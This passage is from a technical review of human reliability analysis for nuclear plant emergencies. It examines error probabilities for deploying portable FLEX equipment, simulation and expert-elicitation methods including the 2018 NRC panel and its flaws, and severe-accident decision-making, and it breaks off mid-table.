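THERP has no error rate for dropping a generator while loading it or crashing the truck. According to EPRI's list of workarounds, some analysts treated the chance of a crash as negligible, and others assumed that the equipment's failure rate already included transport damage. The second assumption is hard to defend with the records Degonish compiled, because a routine test doesn't involve towing a generator through a storm-damaged site.

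Debris creates two unknowns, the time needed to clear it and the chance of failing to clear it. EPRI suggested that estimating the time might be enough, since a worker with a bulldozer will probably get through eventually. But the amount of debris varies so much between events that even the time is hard to estimate.

Laying hose has no THERP entry either. Nonose and colleagues gave it an error probability of zero in an example for an imaginary plant. They reasoned that a few bends don't stop the water, and that workers would notice a serious problem when they checked the flow. They also used zero for moving around the site and for starting a pump engine with a single button. They based these choices on hypothetical interviews and surveys, and recommended that analysts do real ones at an actual plant.

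The argument for assigning an error probability of zero is strongest when a mistake is obvious and easy to fix. If a worker presses the wrong button and the engine doesn't start, the worker will press another. But finding and fixing the mistake takes time, so zero makes sense only if the analyst includes that time elsewhere in the analysis.

*Advancing Human Reliability Analysis Methods for External Events* (Julius, Grobbelaar and Kohlhepp, 2014) states that human reliability analysis doesn't address the repair of failed components, so improvised repair isn't quantified. Such an analysis would give no credit for taking batteries out of cars to power instruments, as workers did at Fukushima Daiichi.

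### Connecting and starting

THERP fits this part best because it has error rates for choosing the wrong breaker, leaving a breaker in the wrong position and connecting a cable badly. EPRI thought the cable figure could reasonably apply to a portable generator, although it was unclear whether THERP's developers had that kind of cable in mind. The 1983 handbook fits newer controls less well. It doesn't cover the touch screen on one FLEX pump or the pull cord that a small generator may have.

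Dividing a task into more steps can make the estimate worse. EPRI reviewed one pump procedure with 30 to 40 steps. If each of 40 steps had a 0.3 percent chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one would be about 11 percent. EPRI considered such results unrealistically high, mainly because analysts can't identify all the ways a crew would notice a mistake. For example, an unexpected alarm might send several people to look for the cause.

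Too much credit for correction makes the estimate too low. An analyst who multiplies an error rate by the miss rates of four checkers soon gets a probability of one in many millions. Nonose and colleagues therefore normally count at most two checks per step. One of their options is to set a minimum error probability of 1 in 100,000 for steps that only the worker checks, and 1 in a million for steps that someone else checks too. An analyst can change the estimate greatly by assuming more or less correction, from none across 40 steps to an unlimited number of checkers.

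### Refuelling

Kim and colleagues left out refuelling, although a generator that runs for days needs refuelling many times. EPRI pointed out that a missed refuelling may not matter much. If a pump has been running for hours, the reactor may be full of water and producing less heat, which leaves time to refill the fuel tank and restart the pump.

Nonose and colleagues worried that adding up the error probability of each refuelling could give a total above 1, so they assumed that workers improve with practice. In their illustration, each refuelling has three steps. The first step keeps its full error probability every time, while the error probabilities of the other two fall to 95 percent of their original value on the second refuelling, then to 86 percent, 50 percent and zero on the next three. If each step started at 0.004, the total for five refuellings would fall from 0.060 to about 0.046.

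The arithmetic doesn't require this assumption, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed 1 when it is calculated as it was for the four actions in the blackout example. Workers may well improve, but they also get tired. The percentages come from THERP's formulas for dependence between steps, not from measurements of how fast people learn to refuel a generator.

### Whether the crew can do it at all

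Before estimating an error probability, an analyst has to decide whether the action is feasible. Julius and colleagues list the minimum considerations: enough time and people, a signal to act, procedures and training, access to the location, and working tools. If the action is not feasible, its error probability is 1.

*Human Reliability Assessment for 'Flex' Equipment* (Reid, 2018) describes a strict version at EDF Energy, which runs nuclear plants in Britain. The company does not claim any action that requires wading, because people can't see holes or obstructions under the water and even shallow water can sweep them away. If an action is feasible, analysts estimate its error probability with the British method NARA.

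In the flooded blackout example, Reid's rule would give the deployment an error probability of 1 if the crew had to wade along one of the routes, however well trained they were.

Once an action is feasible, EDF often needs to claim only modest reliability for it. Reid gives the example of a petrol-driven system that feeds water to the boilers if a station loses all its power. Because such a loss is already so rare, the safety case claims only that the system fails at most one time in ten, which is much easier to defend than a failure probability of 0.006.

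### A starting value of one in ten

Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, two Canadian plant operators, funded a method that avoids a long list of steps. *Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Process for Emergency Mitigation Equipment (EME) Deployment* (MacLeod, Parry and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which covers fetching, transporting and installing the equipment. Analysts estimate errors in the decision to deploy the equipment and in its later operation separately.

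The analyst starts at 0.1, a value consistent with one that the NRC's guidance offers for screening, the first rough pass that shows which actions matter. The analyst then multiplies it according to the conditions. For a high wind, the rules are:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Crew must work during the wind | × 2 for stress and × 2 for physical difficulty |
| Wind exceeds the plant's safety limit during the work | error probability = 1 |
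| Time margin of at least 100% | × 0.5, because the crew can check its own work |
| Time margin of at least 200% and an independent checker | × 0.1 |
| Wind has left debris on the route | double the transport time |

The time margin compares the spare time with the time needed for installation:

time margin = (time window − delay before deployment − transport − installation − start-up) ÷ installation

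A margin of 100 percent means the crew could install everything again if the first attempt went wrong. Suppose the batteries last 240 minutes, the crew declares the extended blackout after 60, and transport takes 45 minutes, installation 60 and start-up 15. That leaves 60 minutes to spare, the same as the installation time, so the margin is 100 percent and the error probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If debris doubles the transport time, the margin falls to 25 percent and the probability rises to 0.1, though even one extra minute of transport would raise the probability to 0.1.

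The estimated error probability ranges from 0.005 to 0.4 across all feasible combinations. MacLeod and colleagues say the method tends to be conservative and its numbers are very uncertain. They took the factors for stress and checking from THERP, but doubled the error probability for physically difficult tasks on judgment alone. The method is easy to apply consistently, which is useful when comparing plants, but this doesn't show that the starting value of 0.1 is correct. The US industry's Nuclear Energy Institute later used the same starting value in its own simplified method.

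### The chance of running out of time

With a fixed margin, the analyst treats a crew that finishes a minute early very differently from one that finishes a minute late. It is better to allow for uncertainty in the time required, R. The crew runs out of time if R is greater than the time available, A.

If A is fixed at a minutes, the probability is 1 − F(a), where F(a) is the probability that the crew finishes within a minutes. If A is uncertain too, and independent of R, the analyst averages over its possible values:

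P(R > A) = ∫ [1 − F(a)] g(a) da

Here g is the probability density of the available time. If both times follow normal distributions, the difference A − R is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. This gives

P(R > A) = Φ(−(μ_A − μ_R) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_R²))

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

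Park, Ulrich and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling FLEX Human Actions Using the EMRALD Dynamic Risk Assessment Tool*, provide numbers for an example at Idaho National Laboratory. On average, the crew takes 5 minutes to declare an extended blackout, 60 to clear debris, 10 to decide what to do and 120 to deploy the generator. That makes 195 minutes, and the crew has 240. The standard deviation of each time is half its mean. If the four times are independent and normal, the standard deviation of the total is

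√(2.5² + 30² + 5² + 60²) ≈ 67 minutes

The available time is fixed, so the probability of running out is Φ(−45 ÷ 67), or about 0.25. The plan would fail about one time in four even if nobody made a mistake, although it has 45 minutes to spare based on average times.

That result depends mostly on the spread. If each standard deviation were a quarter of the mean, the probability would fall to about 0.09, and at a tenth of the mean it would be about 0.0004. With the original spread, the probability would rise to 0.32 if bad conditions slowed every task together, so that the times were perfectly correlated. The shape of the distribution matters less. A lognormal distribution, which rules out negative times, gives 0.22 with the same mean and standard deviation.

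Errors and delays can then go into one estimate. If the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.0062, as in the Korean calculation, and the chance of running out of time is 0.25, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.9938 × 0.75), or about 0.25. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of running out of time. Julius and colleagues found support for this emphasis on delay in records of real earthquakes, where difficult conditions usually delayed operators' actions and less often made them fail. Reid similarly notes that a bad hose connection is easy to see and fix, but the repair takes time.

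### Simulating an extended blackout

Analysts can also simulate the sequence. The laboratory's program, EMRALD, draws a random time for each task, checks whether people or equipment fail, and repeats this many times. In the 2021 study, Park and colleagues ran 100,000 trials of a blackout in which the crew had to deploy a generator and a pump, and later use the pump to refill a water tank.

About 70 percent of the simulated trials failed. Crews ran out of time in 57 percent of all trials and made some other error in 12 percent, while equipment failures accounted for only 0.4 percent. These results depend on inputs that Park and colleagues largely assumed. They took the average times and time windows from earlier research, and set every standard deviation at half the mean because they had so little data. The error probabilities of 5 or 6 percent per action came from SPAR-H, and the model did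 not let crews recover from errors.

The 70 percent figure is not a good prediction of how often FLEX would fail. The largest group of failures came from refilling the tank, which began after an average wait of 20 hours. The rule for standard deviations gave 10 hours for that wait, and the time window was 22 hours, so many late finishes were almost inevitable. The equipment inputs were probably too optimistic, because the model gave a FLEX generator a 0.00286 chance of failing to start, about the same as an installed one.

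Park, Boring and Ulrich presented a newer version in *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (2022). They divided the procedures into small task units and took error rates from a Korean database of simulator performance. Task times came from experiments with operators in the laboratory's control-room simulator. The scenario began with a 15-minute blackout of the control room and included 2 hours and 20 minutes of debris removal. After another 100,000 trials, they compared their error probabilities with those from IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer calculation method.

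| Action | Simulated error probability | Simulated probability of running out of time | IDHEAS-ECA error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an extended blackout | 0.0046 | 0.0056 | 0.0011 to 0.11 |
| Shed electrical loads | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Deploy and connect generators | 0.074 | 0.0047 | 0.0013 to 0.012 |

They called their results similar or a little higher. That is true of the declaration, but the simulated value is 11 times the top of the IDHEAS-ECA range for load shedding and 6 times the top for the generators.

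The share of simulated trials that ended because the crew deployed the generator too late fell about fortyfold, from 19 percent in 2021 to 0.47 percent in 2022. It fell because the new scenario gave crews six hours instead of four and made the delay from debris fixed instead of variable, not because crews had become faster.

This supports the main objection to such simulations, that their results only reflect what the analysts put in. Running 100,000 trials reduces the random error in the calculation but adds no evidence about how long it takes to tow a generator. Park and colleagues partly accept this objection and describe finding empirical values for the spread of times as a primary challenge.

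Park and colleagues defend simulation by arguing that the older methods also rely on judgment, and that more of it is hidden. Analysts usually get the time required from interviews with operators and trainers, then compare that single figure with the time available. In a simulation, a delay in one task carries over to the next, and analysts can see which task most often causes the failure. Park and colleagues also argue that building the model from written procedures makes it more objective. In their scenario, local operators miss some breakers, discover this when they report back, and return to finish the job. A conventional analysis would usually reduce this sequence to one multiplier for recovery.

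The defence is convincing about structure. The hand calculation above shows that average times can hide a serious problem, and a simulation can reveal such problems across dozens of connected tasks. The defence is much weaker as support for the probabilities, because the measured times came from a control-room simulator. They improve the evidence for control-room actions, which already had the most.

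### The Phoenix case study

*Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2025) takes another approach to conditions outside the control room, modelling crews' use of vehicle-mounted power supplies during a blackout after an earthquake. Phoenix combines event sequence diagrams and fault trees with a Bayesian belief network, which links the chance of an error to the conditions that affect it.

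A simple version of the calculation uses only one condition, whether the road is blocked:

P(failure) = P(failure if blocked) × P(blocked) + P(failure if open) × P(open)

Suppose the road has a 30 percent chance of being blocked, and the crew fails 40 percent of the time when it's blocked and 5 percent when it's clear. The overall probability of failure is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.155. A full network combines many conditions this way, including ones that affect each other.

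Cheng and colleagues calculate the probability that crews fail to secure the vehicles, and the effect of inaccessible roads on the whole recovery. The analysts choose the tasks, the ways they can fail and the conditions that matter. *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, a dissertation on the method, combined figures from other reliability methods, plant operating experience and expert estimates to get the numbers in the general Phoenix model. The network represents a blocked road clearly, but someone still has to estimate how much the blockage raises the chance of failure.

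In 2019, the Korean researchers Suh and Kim listed 25 tasks and decisions, from connecting a hose to deciding when to refuel, for which the existing methods had no suitable data. They planned to ask experts for the missing probabilities.

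## The NRC expert panel on portable equipment, 2018

The NRC had already asked experts for the missing probabilities by the time Suh and Kim planned to do so. In 2018 the agency convened six experts for an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' opinions into numbers. It asked them how likely a crew would be to fail at declaring an extended blackout, shedding loads and deploying portable equipment. The experts gave the FLEX strategy as a whole roughly even odds of failing. Xing and colleagues published the results in December 2020.

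The NRC wanted the numbers as benchmarks for IDHEAS-ECA, which it was then developing. *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and colleagues, 2018) lists another aim, to estimate how much each condition, such as poor training, adds to the chance of error, but the panel largely declined to do that.

### Six experts and two scenarios

Three of the experts worked for the NRC. Two were senior risk and reactor analysts, and the third was an engineer who had attended 50 on-site audits of plants' FLEX strategies. The three from industry were a senior reactor operator at Three Mile Island, a former senior operator who had spent five years on the recovery of that plant's damaged reactor, and a consultant who had helped the NRC review FLEX plans. They knew the procedures and training well, but plants had not really used the strategies yet, and the panel's general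 remark was that "we do not have high confidence of its success".

The project team held five teleconferences and one face-to-face workshop at NRC headquarters. Beforehand it sent the experts two packages of data, one on human error rates in nuclear plants and other industries, and one on how conditions change those rates. Each expert wrote down initial estimates, defended them against the others' challenges at the workshop, and could revise them afterwards. The organisers wanted the range of opinion, so they didn't press for a consensus, and they weighted every expert equally.

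The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, the grid fails on a sunny day while one of the plant's two emergency generators is disassembled for maintenance. The other generator is running but could stop at any time, so the plant may set up FLEX equipment as a precaution. When that generator later stops, the crew has to decide whether to declare an extended loss of AC power. The second scenario is the flood from the blackout example.

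The panel estimated error probabilities for five actions: deploying a portable generator, deploying a portable pump, refilling a water storage tank, declaring an extended blackout and shedding loads. It also discussed clearing debris and restoring equipment after load shedding, but found both so uncertain that it suggested treating every error probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The experts assumed that crews had enough time for all the actions, so they estimated only the cognitive part of the IDHEAS error probability. This could leave out a large part of the risk, as the Idaho example showed. The assumption also fits poorly with the declaration, where failure means missing the one-hour deadline.

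### How six opinions became one number

For each task, every expert estimated the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles of the error probability. The worksheet described the 1st percentile as the best case and the 99th as the worst. It described the 50th both as the most likely value, which is the mode, and as the value that the true probability was equally likely to be above or below, which is the median. The two differ in a lopsided distribution. The technical integrators, who ran the elicitation and combined the answers, used the 50th percentile as a mean because the experts told them they had made no distinction.

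The integrators averaged the experts' six estimates at each percentile. For transporting the generator through the flood, the central estimates were 0.2, 0.09, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.17, which average 0.14. The table gives the averaged central estimates, with the averaged 1st and 99th percentiles in brackets.

| Task | Calm day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an extended blackout | 0.31 (0.046–0.66) | 0.19 (0.089–0.35) |
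| Shed electrical loads | 0.063 (0.011–0.22) | 0.08 (0.025–0.31) |
| Decide to use the generator | 0.052 (0.016–0.10) | part of the declaration |
| Transport the generator | 0.057 (0.023–0.27) | 0.14 (0.038–0.52) |
| Connect and start the generator | 0.088 (0.027–0.31) | 0.16 (0.043–0.41) |
| Operate the generator | 0.052 (0.024–0.22) | 0.12 (0.036–0.44) |
| Decide to use the pump | 0.055 (0.034–0.10) | part of the declaration |
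| Transport the pump | 0.058 (0.016–0.33) | 0.12 (0.023–0.47) |
| Connect the pump | 0.078 (0.019–0.27) | 0.13 (0.036–0.45) |
| Start and operate the pump | 0.05 (0.017–0.21) | 0.14 (0.043–0.44) |
| Decide to refill the tank from another source | 0.057 (0.034–0.11) | 0.06 (0.03–0.091) |
| Refill the tank | 0.046 (0.01–0.28) | 0.14 (0.072–0.36) |

Xing and colleagues put these values at about ten times those for well-trained control-room actions.

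### Why the calm day looked harder

The panel put the chance of failing to declare an extended blackout at 0.31 in the calm-weather scenario, the highest number in the table, and at 0.19 in the flood scenario. Both are far above the 0.01 that the NRC later used when it analysed the Duane Arnold windstorm.

The experts' main reason was that they expected the supervisor to hesitate. In a flood, a supervisor can look outside and see that the power is unlikely to come back soon. On the calm day, nothing looks wrong outside, nobody knows when the grid will return, and the fault in the second generator may turn out to be minor, so the supervisor will probably spend most of the hour waiting to see whether power can be restored.

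Declaring also has drawbacks. Load shedding can cut the battery power that workers need to restart the failed generator. It also switches off equipment such as lubricating-oil pumps, and losing them could ruin some of the plant's machinery. The crew then depends on portable machines it hardly knows. If the generator looks fixable, the crew is likely to keep trying to fix it.

The panel knew that crews make this decision on time in simulators, but didn't find that very reassuring, because trainers have to give crews adequate information. In a real blackout, the decision is difficult because that information is missing. The experts compared the declaration with abandoning a control room during a fire. After a fire at one plant, crews who knew they were supposed to leave reported that they would have stayed until staying was physically impossible.

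This explanation is plausible, but the gap between 0.31 and 0.19 may be mostly an arithmetic error. The appendix lists the six central estimates for the flood as 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.29, not 0.19. All three printed averages would be correct if the most pessimistic expert had answered 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, so the printed averages may come from an earlier version of that expert's answers. If the flood's average is 0.29, the calm day is barely harder than the flood. Four experts gave the calm day the higher probability, and two gave the flood the higher one.

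### Adding the tasks together

If the four actions in the blackout example fail independently, the printed estimates for the flood give this chance that they all succeed:

0.81 × 0.92 × (0.86 × 0.84 × 0.88) × (0.88 × 0.87 × 0.86) ≈ 0.31

The first two numbers are for the declaration and load shedding, and the bracketed terms are for the generator and the pump. By this calculation, the strategy would fail about 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent with the corrected average for the declaration. The calculation leaves out debris clearing. An error probability that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5, and including debris clearing at that value would raise the failure rate from 69 percent to 84 percent.

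For the calm day, the same calculation gives 61 percent, or 57 percent if declaring the extended blackout also settles the decisions to use the generator and the pump. Both figures are probably too low for a full blackout, because the experts assumed that one emergency generator was still running when they estimated the error probabilities for the pump and generator tasks. They thought those probabilities would be two to five times higher if both emergency generators had failed.

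Xing and colleagues report a combined failure probability of 0.55, but they don't show how they calculated it or say which scenario it applies to. They also asked the experts directly how likely the whole strategy was to fail. The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.51, which the team considered close enough to 0.55 to serve as a sanity check.

The agreement looks weaker when the calculation is done separately for each expert. Their central estimates for the flood imply overall failure probabilities from 0.41 to 0.89. Four of the six are above 0.6, the highest answer any expert gave to the direct question.

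The mismatch has a few possible explanations. The experts may have had the calm day in mind when they answered the direct question. They may also have expected failures to occur together. A badly trained crew might fail at several tasks while a well-trained one completes them all, which would make the chance of at least one failure lower than it would be if the tasks were independent. Or dividing the work into tasks may make failure seem more likely, as EPRI found when it added up the errors in a procedure with 40 steps.

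Strictly, central estimates shouldn't be multiplied like this. If the uncertainties are independent, multiplying the means gives the mean of the product, but the same rule does not hold for medians. The experts' ranges mostly extend much further above the median than below it, so the true means are probably higher than the medians, and the combined failure probability is probably higher too.

Even if the two estimates, 0.55 and 0.51, had matched exactly, that would have been weak evidence that either was accurate. It would have shown that the experts' answers were consistent with each other. But the same six people gave both sets of answers, with the same beliefs about training and equipment, so if they were too pessimistic about the parts, they were probably too pessimistic about the whole.

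Load shedding allows a better, though rough, check against evidence from outside the panel. The worker in the scenario has to open 18 breakers in two places, and missing any of them counts as failure. At the German rate of one error in 490 breaker operations, the chance of at least one error in 18 is about 0.036. The panel's estimates were about twice as high, at 0.063 for the calm day and 0.08 for the flood. That seems reasonable for hurried work in poor light with nobody checking, but the experts had seen the German data, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The panel's record also includes an objection that the failure criterion is wrong, because a worker who opens 17 of the 18 breakers has still saved much of the battery.

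### Training and unfamiliarity

The flood only roughly doubled the estimates for the physical work of transporting, connecting and operating the generator. The experts thought the main problems, infrequent training and an unfamiliar situation, were already present on the calm day.

FLEX training was not part of the Systematic Approach to Training, the formal system that nuclear plants use to design and repeat their operator training. Sessions took place every two to four years, with proposals to hold them every six to eight. The panel expected proficiency to fall steeply after four years, especially with large machines. No firm standard defined adequate training, so staff at one plant who took half a day to start the pumps might still have counted as adequately trained.

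The experts also worried about small practical problems. The hitch on the truck may not fit the trailer. Some FLEX equipment has a touch screen, so an operator in extreme cold has to take off their gloves to use it. After connecting a long hose, a worker may have no instrument to show whether the water is reaching the right place.

Some experts would have given FLEX no credit until the formal training system covered it. Others would have cut their estimates about tenfold once it did. Dividing all the flood estimates by ten would reduce the overall failure probability from 69 percent to about 10 percent, so the result could depend heavily on how much difference experts think training makes.

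The panel had little basis for the factor of ten. The project team had asked the experts how much each condition on its own changes the error probability, but only two experts gave numbers, and those were limited. The panel argued that the question was artificial because conditions rarely change one at a time, and that the answer should come from research instead of expert judgment. This position is sensible and applies equally to the effect of formal training.

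### How far the experts disagreed

Xing and colleagues write that estimates for the same action could vary by up to a factor of ten, but in 10 of the 21 sets of estimates in their appendix, the highest central value is more than ten times the lowest. Estimates for deciding to use the generator on the calm day ran from 0.001 to 0.17. Estimates for declaring an extended blackout in the flood ran from 0.01 to 0.8.

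The experts' estimates differed partly because they disagreed about how stress affects crews. One expert believed that it makes errors more likely, while another thought it hardly affects experienced crews. The experts also used different starting points. Two anchored their estimates to values from SPAR-H, and the other four relied more on their own experience and the data packages.

Some of the experts were picturing different plants. One estimated the probability of an error in connecting the generator during the flood at 0.01 and assumed that the equipment was indoors. Another estimated 0.3 and described wind, rain and doors that someone had to prop open. They might have agreed if both had imagined the same conditions. The team concluded that it should have held a separate meeting to settle the scenarios, though the experts doubted that anyone could specify every detail in advance.

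Averaging the end points of the experts' distributions hid much of their disagreement. For declaring an extended blackout in the flood, the published range is 0.089 to 0.35, which looks like a 98 percent range for the panel as a whole. Three of the six experts' central estimates, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, fall outside it. If the integrators had pooled the six distributions instead, the range would have run from below 0.01 to above 0.8.

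The result also depends on the type of average. The integrators used the arithmetic mean but also calculated the geometric mean, which gives less influence to high estimates and more to low ones. For the same declaration, the geometric mean is about 0.15, about half the corrected arithmetic mean of 0.29. The team preferred the arithmetic mean partly because research suggests that it works better when experts are poorly calibrated, for example when events they call 10 percent likely happen much more or less often than that. The team had no direct data for calibrating the panel.

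### Whether anyone can estimate the effect of unknown events

One expert objected to including scenario familiarity in the team's list of factors. The expert argued that if "unfamiliar" means crews haven't practised a scenario or feel uneasy about it, factors such as training and stress already cover it. If it means a "black swan", an event nobody foresaw, nobody can quantify its effect, because "we don't know what we don't know".

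The first half of the objection rightly warns against counting the same problem twice. The second half is convincing for particular surprises, since an analyst in 2018 could hardly have drawn a branch for the replacement control panels that disabled generators at River Bend. But analysts can sometimes estimate how often surprises occur without knowing what the next one will be. For example, an inspector who has checked the generators at many plants could count how many had a hidden fault of any kind. This doesn't help much with an extended blackout, because there are almost no past events in which to count the surprises.

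Xing and colleagues kept the factor because their rule was to drop one only if every expert considered it irrelevant. The panel also made some allowance for unforeseen problems, which it cited in defending the overall estimate of 0.51. The estimates for individual tasks, however, apply to the two scenarios as written, and the team warned against using them outside those assumptions. These estimates don't include the chance that a real flood breaks something the scenario left intact.

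### The "fundamental flaw"

Xing and colleagues make the most serious criticism of their own study. They write that the integrators should have asked each expert how the probability was distributed between the best case and the worst. The integrators didn't, because the experts felt they had too little experience with FLEX to judge the shape of the distribution. The team therefore had no full distributions to combine, which they called a "fundamental flaw in this elicitation and its results".

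A risk model needs a mean, and three percentiles leave the mean very uncertain when the shape of the distribution is unknown. One expert gave 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 for transporting the generator through the flood. The mean is about 0.06 if most of the probability lies close to the lower end of each interval, and about 0.50 if most of it lies close to the upper end. The integrators used 0.1.

The experts understandably did not give full probability curves. Someone who has never seen a crew tow a generator through a flood may be able to say that failure is neither rare nor certain, but a full curve would suggest more knowledge than they have. The team could still have offered a few simple curves, asked each expert which came closest to their view, and shown how much the choice changed the result.

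The NRC considered the numbers useful anyway. *Utilization of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis* (Xing, 2019), a memo from February 2019, reported that two of the study's authors had reviewed a conference presentation, a draft paper and a summary of the results. They judged the material useful for licensing reviews that rely on risk estimates and recommended making it public. The full report, which describes the flaw, followed almost two years later.

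### The 2024 guidance

The panel followed a white paper on expert elicitation that the NRC issued in 2016. In November 2024 the agency published an updated version, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). It has the same basic structure of seven principles and ten steps, from defining the problem to peer review.

Under NUREG-2255, staff can scale the steps of an elicitation to suit the problem, but if they omit one they need additional information before the elicitation counts as complete. The FLEX project took shortcuts of this kind. It ran no pilot apart from a brief exercise during a call. It held one workshop instead of the three the white paper recommended, and replaced the others with calls and emails. Its two peer reviewers commented throughout but never wrote a final assessment.

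The NRC also tells its staff to collect data where they can, and not to choose expert elicitation just to save money, since a proper elicitation takes significant time and money. Xing and colleagues had justified the FLEX panel partly by saying it was quicker and cheaper than gathering performance data from training.

The new guidance would not necessarily have prevented the fundamental flaw, because the 2016 white paper already called for full distributions and the project team departed from it. NUREG-2255 doesn't provide mathematical methods for combining experts' distributions, and it defers advice on weighting experts to future work.

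Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried out the guidance before its final publication. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop with four NRC specialists and two from industry. Two more people from industry contributed by email. The workshop covered how analysts should estimate the time a crew needs and the time it has, the part of the error probability that the FLEX panel had set aside.

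The organisers asked for experience and good practice, not numbers, and lacked the resources for the peer review that the guidance recommends. Coles and colleagues concluded that even a small project benefits from a structured process. But nobody at the workshop estimated a probability, so the trial couldn't test whether the guidance makes experts' probabilities more accurate.

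## Decisions after the core begins to melt

The FLEX panel estimated how often crews would fail at actions meant to keep the core cool. Suppose the crew in the blackout example fails. The portable generator never starts, the batteries run out after four hours, and the core overheats and begins to melt. People can still get water to the core, lower the reactor's pressure and try to keep the containment intact. A Level 2 assessment needs a probability that they fail at each of these tasks, but most of the available methods date from when analysts cared mainly about preventing the melt.

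### Who decides, and on what information

*Application of SPAR-H Method in Level 2 PSA-HRA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how authority passes from the control room to the technical support centre. The shift supervisor or a technical adviser judges that the severe accident management guidelines (SAMGs) apply once the temperature at the core exit passes 650°C, and the chief emergency director approves the switch to them. The control-room crew then follows a guideline of immediate actions until the technical support centre is ready. From then on, the centre's staff diagnose the accident and choose a strategy, and the control-room crew carries it out and reports the state of the plant to them.

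At Swiss plants, the head of the emergency response team makes the final decision, with advice from SAMG specialists and sometimes outside experts. Some measures also need the authorities' agreement, and all of this takes time. Fauchille, Bonneville and Maguer (2014), in *Experience feedback from Fukushima towards Human Reliability Analysis*, write that the French crisis organisation is supposed to be available four hours after an accident begins. In the blackout example, it would arrive just as the batteries ran out and the instruments lost power.

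Instruments that still have power may give wrong readings. St. Germain, Boring and colleagues note in *Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA* that conditions may exceed an instrument's calibrated range, and that staff may not realise the reading is wrong. At Fukushima, the loss of power also disabled the display system that normally gave the control room, the site's crisis centre and the Tokyo headquarters the same data. People relayed readings by telephone instead, and Fauchille and colleagues report that some information was lost.

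The options can themselves cause harm. Venting can save the containment, as the managers of Fukushima's Unit 1 hoped, but it releases radioactive gas. Water cools an overheated core, but the steam can react with the hot metal and produce hydrogen. Someone who goes to open a valve by hand may receive a high dose of radiation. Emergency procedures used before core damage lead towards a state that everyone recognises as success, whereas the SAMGs often offer only a choice between bad outcomes.

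### What counts as an error

Suppose, using invented numbers, that venting now would release one unit of radioactivity, while waiting would release nothing if the containment holds and 50 units if it breaks. If the chance of a break is 1 percent, waiting has an expected release of half a unit and is better than venting. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting has an expected release of 5 units and venting is better. But even then, a team that waited would see no release nine times out of ten, and its decision would look wise.

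The better choice changes when the chance passes 2 percent. A team with failing instruments could hardly tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, and the outcome of a single accident wouldn't show which estimate was right. Two competent analysts could therefore study the same decision for years and still disagree about whether it was an error.

Risk analysts mostly avoid this problem by counting only whether people carry out a particular measure in time. Fauchille and colleagues count an action as failed if nobody implements it or if it comes too late to prevent further damage. This works when almost any engineer would agree that the measure is needed. It works badly for venting, because a team that held off for good reasons counts as a failure and one that vented unnecessarily counts as a success.

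The definition also misses errors of commission, which are harmful actions such as stopping the injection at Fukushima's Unit 3. In *Applicability of Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Severe Accidents*, Boring, St. Germain and colleagues (2015) expect these errors to matter more after core damage than before it, because staff have to improvise from their knowledge of the plant. They found that research on such errors had concentrated on Level 1.

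### THERP values and the Swiss difficulty table

Several European studies reused THERP, as other studies did for portable equipment. A German study applied it to filtered containment venting, and the utility Iberdrola applied it to a boiling water reactor in Spain. The Belgian firm Tractebel combined it with SPAR-H.

Raganelli and Kirwan give the usual justification, that people operate the same systems in a severe accident as in the accidents the plant was designed for. This is reasonable for turning a valve in an accessible room, but much less convincing for deciding to turn it. Boring and colleagues think using THERP after core damage probably stretches the method beyond the situations it was meant for.

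At the Swiss plant Beznau, Richner developed a simpler approach in 2006 for actions under the SAMGs. It condenses THERP and ASEP, a closely related method, into a single table. The analyst rates a task's difficulty, mainly from the time available, and reads the corresponding probability from the table. The study assigned separate probabilities to diagnosis and execution and added them. Richner acknowledged that the results were much less accurate than those of the plant's Level 1 model, and Boring and colleagues compare the approach to a screening analysis.

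A Canadian plant operator used a similar scale, and St. Germain and colleagues report some of its values. Diagnosis or execution gets an error probability of 0.001 if its difficulty is low, 0.01 if medium and 0.1 if high. The table is quick to use and easy to check. But each step is a factor of ten, so when an analyst is unsure whether a task is "medium" or "high", the choice changes the estimate tenfold.

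### SPAR-H adapted for severe accidents

SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking and deciding, and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including time, stress, complexity, training and procedures, and each rating has a multiplier. The analyst applies the multipliers to each starting probability, then adds the two results to get the error probability for the whole task.

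St. Germain and colleagues adapted the method in a joint project of Idaho National Laboratory and the Canadian nuclear regulator. They kept the base probabilities and the multipliers but removed ratings that seemed too favourable for a melting core. Analysts must always rate stress as at least "high", which doubles the error probability. They can no longer call a diagnosis obvious or a crew highly experienced, because no plant has much experience of severe accidents. The team also advised rating decisions under the SAMGs as at least moderately complex, which doubles the probability again. They called this an initial concept, to be tested against further expert opinion.

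They then used SPAR-H to re-estimate three actions from the Canadian operator's risk assessment:

| Action | Operator's estimate | SPAR-H estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start low-pressure emergency cooling, with emergency power already running | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Restart the shutdown cooling system | 0.011 | 0.024 |
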